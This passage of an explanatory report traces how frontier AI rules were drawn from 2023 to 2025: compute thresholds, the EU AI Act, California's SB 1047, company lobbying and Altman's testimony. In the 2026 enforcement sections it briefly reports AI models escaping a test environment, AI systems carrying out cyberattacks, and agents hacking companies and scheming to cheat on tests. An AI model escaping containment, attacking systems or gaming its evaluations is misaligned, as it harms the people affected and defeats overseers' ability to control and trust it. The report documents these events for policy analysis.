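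For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins or DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A biological model could therefore come under the order with about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

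The order also covered computing clusters, if their theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations a second and fast networking linked their machines. The two general lines fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

At full speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold for clusters could train a model at the threshold for models in under two weeks. Real training runs are well below the theoretical maximum speed, so training would take about a month. The government would learn about machines able to produce a covered model as well as the models themselves.

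Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release anything, so this was much weaker than the licences Altman had proposed. The rest of the order covered existing AI as well as future models. It required agencies to protect privacy when using data, and to assess how existing uses of AI might make power grids and other critical infrastructure more vulnerable.

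### Bletchley and Brussels include GPT-4

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration says particular risks arise at the frontier of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also includes some specialised systems that could cause harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the British government had already used nearly the same definition while preparing for the summit.

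The July pledge covered only models that exceeded the best available, while the declaration also covered those that matched them, which included GPT-4. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of these models. The declaration imposes no duties. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies, and they asked companies to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities.

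The EU's definition is similar. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model may pose systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses compute to presume this before anyone has fully tested the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the presumption applies above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

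GPT-4 was at about twice the EU threshold. In a Q&A published in December 2023, just after negotiators reached agreement, the European Commission said that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the reasoning: the most advanced models at any time may pose new risks because they push the state of the art, and some weaker models may do so because of how many people they reach.

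A Commission consultation paper, available from the digital policy group Open Future (2025), describes two sets of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright, however capable the model is. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces a further requirement that providers notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

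The Act is more lenient toward existing models than its threshold suggests. Providers had to comply from August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. GPT-4 was in the class that the EU considered risky, yet OpenAI had more than three years after the Parliament's vote to bring it into compliance.

| Instrument | Line | Existing models covered at adoption | Duties | Status in late 2026 |
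|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | More powerful than any released model | None, by definition | Voluntary testing, security, labels and reports | AGORA still lists them as enacted; no expiry date or penalty |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | No known general-purpose model; biological models uncertain | Report training, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
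| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | GPT-4 and any equals | None binding | Still a political statement; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, approved March 2024 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 and probably Gemini, with time to comply | Assess and reduce systemic risks; notify the AI Office | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |

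The American compute threshold, 10^26, was ten times the European one, a gap equal to about twenty months of growth in training compute at the pace of the time. The higher threshold exempted GPT-4 and roughly the next generation of models.

### Where the lines came from

The idea of regulating "frontier" models reached officials largely through *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in early July 2023 by Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and 23 co-authors. The co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences.

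The White House commitments followed about two weeks later. CNAS, two of whose researchers had worked on the paper by Anderljung and his colleagues, cited it as an argument for the commitments' scope. Ee and O'Brien of GovAI, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. But the White House text defined frontier models by comparison with products already on sale, which excluded every existing model. Anderljung and his colleagues had defined them by danger, so an existing model could qualify.

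Five days after the announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft used the second definition themselves when they founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as those exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The close match in wording suggests a common origin, but the companies could have either given the phrase to the White House or taken it from the pledge, which was published first.

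The order does not explain the choice of 10^26, but Anderljung and his colleagues had given the same number as an example of a compute threshold, in an appendix to a paper published less than four months before the order. This is the best evidence that people from the companies influenced the American threshold, though it concerns expert co-authors rather than chief executives. It is also weaker than it looks, because an official who wanted a round number that covered only models stronger than GPT-4 would have arrived at 10^26 without the paper.

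The EU explained its use of compute in Recital 111, which calls compute one of the relevant approximations of capability, describes the threshold as "initial", and says officials should add other tests. The Commission's explanations measure risk against the best models that existed in 2023.

### Lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI had begun lobbying on the AI Act before it released ChatGPT. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on high-risk ones, such as those for hiring. By 2022 legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk too. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing against this, which Billy Perrigo obtained and described in TIME in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers might use it in high-risk ways.

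OpenAI's argument was only about its current model and who should be responsible for it, since a rule based on use would put most of the burden on OpenAI's customers. The version that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, a separate and shorter list of duties. This was much of what OpenAI had asked for, though Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment.

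In Europe, Altman was also less welcoming to regulation than he had been in his Senate testimony. On May 24, 2023, eight days after he asked senators to require licences, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He worried, among other things, that the draft could classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

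The most serious threat to the rules for foundation models came from governments. In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with the American labs. The governments' case was about whether Europe could build its own industry, and it did not depend on the claim that current models were harmless. The final text kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the most demanding ones for models with systemic risk.

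In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), experts who follow European policy described this episode. Two independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision exempting it. Another described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold and widen an exemption for open-source models. If companies did try to raise the threshold, they failed to get it above the compute used to train GPT-4.

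### Interviews about industry influence

The study by Wei and colleagues is mainly about the United States, where AI policy was still taking shape between January and March 2024. In January and February, the lead author held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics or researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three were with people in European civil society and one was with someone at a British think tank. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

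The interviewer asked how companies were influencing policy. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10 and control of information in 9. Seven mentioned the status of executives and technical experts, and seven mentioned the media. Most worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protected large companies from competitors. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. The fear that licences would protect the leading companies had been common in 2023. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) reported this fear when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licences for highly capable models on the day of the White House announcement.

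Agenda-setting is the channel closest to the leaders' message, but the paper's examples of it are mostly different, and none contrasts limited current models with powerful future ones. Companies told officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, presented safety and innovation as opposites, moved discussions into technical detail, and promoted their own practices as default standards. One interviewee thought announcements such as the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Some executives who opposed rules even told officials that people who really understood AI were not worried about it.

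Interviews suit this subject because much lobbying is private, but they leave much uncertain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose experts at random. They also showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this probably made some channels easier to mention. The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much it changed any law. An industry critic who sees an executive with an official at a private dinner knows that the executive had access, but may know no more than anyone else about what the official decided afterwards.

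Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both company influence and an outcome against the public interest. Whether exempting GPT-4 was against the public interest depends on how dangerous one thinks GPT-4 was.

### Did the leaders' message set the American scope?

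The case that leaders' descriptions of their models shaped the rules is strongest for the July commitments. Altman had told Hirono that licences were not meant for current capabilities, and OpenAI's founders had asked governments to leave models below a high threshold alone. The pledge then exempted the companies' existing products by name. But the pledge was voluntary and could not cover GPT-4 without OpenAI's consent, so the companies did not need to persuade officials of anything about GPT-4. They could refuse to sign, and officials who wanted a quick agreement had reason to accept a narrow one.

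A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) said that social media had shown the harm powerful technology can do without safeguards. Blumenthal had given the same reason in the Senate. This stated motive had little to do with superintelligence. It is a reason to act before a product has hundreds of millions of users, which leads naturally to rules for the next model, though it would also have justified rules for ChatGPT.

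The executive order's text suggests practical reasons for its reporting threshold. Companies had to report training in advance, which is of little use for a finished model. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, so the drafters did not assume that only the largest systems could be dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce could change either threshold without waiting for Congress.

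The Bletchley Declaration is further evidence that American officials were concerned about the best current models but chose to begin mandatory reporting with the next ones. Biden had signed an order whose general reporting threshold exempted GPT-4. Two days later, his government endorsed the declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and defined frontier AI in a way that included GPT-4. If the administration had been convinced that existing models were harmless tools, it would have had reason to object.

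The EU is the main test of whether hearing that current models were limited was enough to make legislators exempt them. Its officials dealt with the same companies and had OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and Altman's public complaints. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that 77 percent of senior Commission figures' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Yet the EU reached a different result and did not exempt GPT-4.

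The comparison is limited because the two governments differed in more than their response to the message. The EU had been working on a binding law for existing products since 2021, while Biden had no new statute and needed either the companies' consent or an old defence law. Most of the affected companies were also American. The European result makes it unlikely that the leaders' message was decisive alone, but it may still have mattered in Washington, where officials had fewer powers and the companies could refuse. Its clearest contribution was probably to make frontier models the target of regulation, though where officials set the threshold depended more on what they had the power to require.

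### What became of the four instruments

The July commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify whether a state law would count, and it sets no penalty for a company that stops complying. The meaning of "current industry frontier" also became less clear over time. If it means the frontier in July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model released since then, but if the frontier moves with the industry, they do not cover a model that only matches the best of a company's rivals.

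President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed the order's general threshold, came out a month later, though the order may have required reports on training runs that were in progress before it was revoked.

In Europe, the 10^25 threshold was still in place in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on August 2, a year after the duties began. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems (Gao Ya, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit has a staff of only 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement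 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, so they addressed the ordinary harms of existing products as well as the dangers of the strongest models.

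By then the Commission had a more urgent reason to use its powers. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their systems.

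The EU meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk uses. Gao gives the new dates as December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Rules for the most capable models take effect first, as one would expect if the distraction argument were right. But the postponement was part of a wider revision of the Act, and the dates don't show that it was connected to what company leaders said in 2023.

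The October investigation also exposed a problem with the Act's scope that no compute threshold can solve. Many of the Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

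## 2024: California's bill for models not yet built

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It proposed binding duties for developers of models larger than any then known, close to what Altman and Amodei had asked the US Senate for a year earlier. Their responses to it therefore show how far they supported regulating future models once a legislature was ready to act. One of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the non-profit whose statement on extinction Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed. Both chambers passed the bill in late August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

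### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The compute figure matched the one in Biden's executive order. The two conditions coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations:

$100 million ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations

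When computing is cheaper than that, the cost condition determines which models are covered. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and is exempt, and a run must exceed 2 × 10^26 to be covered. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute figure every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million floor, which would have risen with inflation. The agency therefore could not have covered a model that cost less than the floor to train, however dangerous the model proved to be.

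In June, legislative staff wrote in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill's threshold covered models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", trained with about ten times the compute of any existing model. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute puts the ratio at about five. Staff asked whether GPT-4 could cause the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." They wanted the agency to be able to move the threshold because a model of GPT-4's size might one day become dangerous as methods improved, and models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless.

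The leaders' message would lead one to expect this judgement about current models, and here it is part of the official explanation of a threshold. But the staff cited nobody for it, and the closest company statement, from Anthropic, came five weeks later. The leaders' influence on the staff's sense of urgency is clearer. The staff named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories of the extinction statement, then wrote that the need to respond now was evident. They also relied on academics, the letter calling for a pause, and a warning from current and former employees of AI companies, so the leaders were only some of the people who persuaded them.

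The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer was supposed to stay responsible. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could manage this. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, about 65 million times as many. Someone else could therefore alter a model using a tiny fraction of the compute that would make them responsible for it. In what looks like a drafting error, the final text also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally,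 this excludes nearly all fine-tuned copies.

### Duties and liability

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a written plan, called a safety and security protocol, for testing the model and limiting its risks. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire an independent auditor every year from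 2026, and let employees take their concerns to the state.

The bill was much milder than the licensing agency Altman had described in 2023, because developers would not have needed a licence. They would have assessed their own models and decided whether to release them, and the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

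Earlier versions were stricter. In March the bill required a developer to determine that a model would be safe before starting to train it, according to a coalition letter opposing the bill from CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. The last round of amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, as Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. They dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency.

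### Anthropic bargains

Many of these changes followed Anthropic's requests. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company repeated the leaders' message almost word for word, writing that present systems were "in most cases not yet capable of such harm" but very likely would be in the near future. It also said that private firms lacked adequate incentives to manage the danger.

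Anthropic's main objection was to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. It had written the industry's first policy of this kind less than a year before, and found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It feared that officials with no experience of building such models would make the wrong precautions compulsory. It wanted companies to write their own protocols and to share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that a developer owes the public a duty to try to prevent misuse, because it can train a model to refuse. A court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer could not have prevented them.

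| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main powers moved to another agency |
| Restrict enforcement before harm | Penalties restricted to harm or imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier |
| Make the protocol's quality count towards reasonable care | Adopted |
| Let the agency raise the coverage threshold | Agency could move the compute figure either way |
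| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Drop uniform pricing rules | Dropped |

Anthropic's request about the threshold is the most surprising, because the company expected dangerous models soon yet wanted the agency to use its power over the threshold to cover fewer models as evidence came in. Altman, by contrast, had told senators that such a threshold might have to be lowered.

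A weakness of relying on liability after the event is that most of the harm would fall on people other than those who chose not to guard against it, and no company can compensate for mass casualties. This weakness is nearly explicit in the letter, which presented the scheme as attractive to people who doubted catastrophic risk because they could decline to guard against it "at their own peril".

Amodei wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill was halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had wanted, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. Amodei had told senators two to three years in July 2023, so the earliest date had slipped by only a month, to August 2025, and the latest by about a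 year, to mid-2027. Anthropic also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, so dangerous models could arrive a year before the government was ready to write such rules.

Amodei never formally endorsed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had declined to support or oppose it explicitly, while Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted the company as a cautious supporter.

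### OpenAI opposes

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on the same day as Amodei. The letter from OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. Kwon wrote that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise. A patchwork of state laws, he argued, would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California. He said states could deal with issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes.

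This is odd if the distraction argument is right, because OpenAI was directing California towards present harms and away from future models. The letter did not call the future dangers speculative or rely on the claim that current models were limited.

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener was nearly right, because although Kwon named the protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board, his complaint was that a state would be in charge of them. It is less clear what federal rules Kwon wanted. He endorsed three bills in Congress that, by his own description, would support the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education, none of which obliges a developer to do anything. He did not mention the framework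 for federal licensing that Blumenthal and Hawley had published in September 2023, which was much closer to Altman's testimony.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, answered the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." They pointed out that most of the bill's requirements repeated promises OpenAI had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. They dismissed the warning about an exodus because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California and OpenAI had made a similar threat in Europe without carrying it out. They agreed with OpenAI about current models, writing that past safety failures had not been catastrophic only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

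### Google, Meta, Musk and the employees

Alice Friend, Google's head of policy for AI and emerging technology, wrote in June that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks and harms, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had the most to fear from the fine-tuning rule, because it published its models' weights and could not control what others did with them. The shutdown duty was less of a threat than some open-source developers believed, because it applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

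Musk supported the bill, which he described as a "tough call" in an August 26 post that Fortune (2024) quoted. He wrote that for over twenty years he had favoured regulating AI like any other product that might endanger the public. His company was then working on Grok-3, which passed the bill's compute threshold less than five months after the veto, so the bill's duties would have applied to his own company almost immediately. They would have applied to his competitors too, but OpenAI was in the same position and opposed the bill.

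In September about 120 current and former employees of the leading labs asked Newsom to sign the bill. Their statement, in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), said the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" and that companies could feasibly test for them. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, of whom 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They are a tiny share of those firms' staff and not a random sample, but their signatures show that some of the people building the models shared the leaders' forecast and thought the bill was a reasonable response.

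### What follows from weak models

While the legislature was considering the bill, Altman was publicly criticizing the model his company sold. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where the technology needed to be, and that he expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he told students that GPT-4 was the dumbest model they would ever have to use again and that its successor would be much smarter.

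These remarks help promote the next product. They are also the premise of SB 1047, which did not cover GPT-4 but applied to later models. In May, on the All-In podcast, Altman again called for an international agency to oversee the powerful systems he expected in the "not-so-distant future", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations*. But he was uneasy about proposals in California. According to *In conversation with Sam Altman*, Recall's summary of the interview, he objected to laws that would require government audits before release and preferred an agency that could adapt as the field changed. SB 1047 still included such an agency at the time, though at the state level, and Anthropic later asked legislators to remove it.

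Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought existing systems were weak, and opposed the bill. He wrote on X that May that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people, researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He compared the effort to trying to make jet airliners safe in 1925, before anyone had built one. In his view, language models lacked a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and training larger ones would not supply these. If he was right, reaching the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would not bring a model closer to being dangerous. He wanted governments to regulate applications rather than research, because he thought developers who were liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing their models openly.

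Altman and LeCun could both think GPT-4 was poor and still disagree about whether the same methods, with more computing, would soon produce dangerous abilities. The case for the bill depended on that question. Even if LeCun was right about intelligence, his argument did not settle whether a model could enable a critical harm, which was the bill's test. A model can help someone write malware without understanding the world as a cat does.

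Industry groups made a simpler version of his case. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature. These opponents thought regulation could wait because current models were limited, a fact Anthropic had treated as a reason to prepare.

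### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's chief objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and compute. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and the public might feel safe because the state was watching the large ones. OpenAI's o1, released seventeen days before the veto, was fresh evidence for this because it used extra computing on each question, which no training threshold counted. Even GPT-5, the successor Altman had been promising, may have fallen below the line. The $100 million floor made the problem worse because the agency could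 not lower it. But leaving out some dangerous models is a reason to widen a bill, and widening this one would have brought in the smaller firms whose innovation Newsom also wanted to protect. Wiener made much the same complaint in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

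Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large one. In 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery had given senators the same argument for regulating uses. It works better for hiring software than for the harms SB 1047 covered. As Hirono had objected then, one model can serve both harmless and harmful uses, so a developer who has to test whether a model can help with pathogens must test the whole model. The bill also placed few requirements on basic functions as such. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported it, wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it.

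Newsom also wanted rules that could adapt and were based on evidence and "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The bill allowed for some change, since it provided for yearly updates to the threshold and let companies revise their protocols. The demand for evidence is harder to meet, because nobody can collect data on harm from models that do not exist. The evidence for a law about them has to be a forecast. In 2024 the best-informed forecasts came from companies with an interest in the result, so Newsom could reasonably want an independent one. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend it.

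After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Li, of Stanford, had publicly opposed the bill. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. By September 2026, the sponsors of three state frontier AI laws could argue from existing models rather than ones not yet built. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents hacking real companies and scheming to cheat on tests.

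### Whether the leaders' support lapsed

Altman had asked for a national agency and an international one, never for fifty state regulators, so OpenAI's opposition does not directly contradict his testimony. A company can sincerely want one set of rules. But OpenAI offered no binding federal alternative, even though SB 1047 required less than Altman had asked for, and this weakens the explanation. In Europe, where a patchwork of rules was not the issue, OpenAI had objected on other grounds. The cases differ because the European rules covered GPT-4 and the Californian ones did not, but in both OpenAI favoured regulation in general and resisted the specific legislation proposed. Blumenthal had told Altman in 2023 that industries usually behave like this.

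Anthropic's conduct looks more like an honest dispute about the bill's design. It listed its objections, got many of the changes it wanted and then revised its judgement, which a company that only wanted to defeat the bill would have had no reason to do. Even so, its position had softened since 2023, when Amodei asked for mandatory tests that a model must pass before release. A year later, his company did not want the state to decide what a safety protocol should contain. Anthropic's experience with its own policy may explain the change, as it claimed in its July letter, but the effect was to leave more of the decision with the company.

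Google and Meta are poor evidence of a lapse, because neither had asked for anything like this bill.

The timing may explain part of OpenAI's retreat. When Altman called for licensing in May 2023, there was no agreed threshold for which models would need a licence and no date for when they would arrive, so supporting the idea placed no burden on OpenAI. By August 2024 the threshold was 10^26 operations, and the next generation of training runs was approaching it. But Anthropic and xAI faced the same prospect, and Anthropic gave the bill qualified approval while xAI's owner endorsed it, so the approaching burden did not determine a company's position.

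## 2025: nearer forecasts and lighter rules

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to Congress for the first time in two years. He now expected AGI within four years, and he opposed the kind of licence he had once proposed for it. Other leaders also predicted that AGI would arrive soon, and several large companies wanted lighter rules than they had wanted in 2023. In January, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best.

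### Altman's second testimony

The hearing before the Senate Commerce Committee was about beating China, and Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued for deregulation before any witness spoke. He credited America's lead in technology to the light rules of the 1990s, including a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He also said that California had overwhelmingly defeated SB 1047, but the bill failed only because Newsom vetoed it.

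Altman (2025) wrote in *Testimony of Sam Altman* that he was confident AGI would arrive during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He defined it loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman had told Cruz that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, and in 2023 Altman had told senators it might take a long time. He now expected AI agents that could handle sophisticated software engineering in 2025, and thought AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He wrote that AGI would create new risks, and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly for this reason. He asked for chips, energy and data centres, and did not mention a regulator.

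Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. The question was loaded and misdescribed Europe, where companies must assess their most capable models and notify officials but don't need permission to release them. Altman spent the rest of his answer on chips, training data and whether American products could win abroad. He did not consider whether approval might make sense for a few dangerous models, although his "number one" recommendation in 2023 had been a licensing agency, as GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* noted.

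Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he knew of nobody on the committee who wanted European-style approval, so Altman's replies about milder measures are more informative. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." But he told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, agreed with another senator that rules should depend on risk, and called outside testing a critical part of OpenAI's process. He wanted one light federal framework because he could not imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules.

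Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also changed position. He had endorsed licences for highly capable models in July 2023 but now warned that pre-approval would slow innovation, so the reasons for Altman's change were probably not unique to him.

Altman no longer called current models weak. He said that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and that scientists at the national laboratories had found earlier models merely interesting but thought the newest ones had really changed their work. He still called AI a tool, as he had in 2023 when he asked for later models to be licensed, but he now used that description to argue that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they used existing models.

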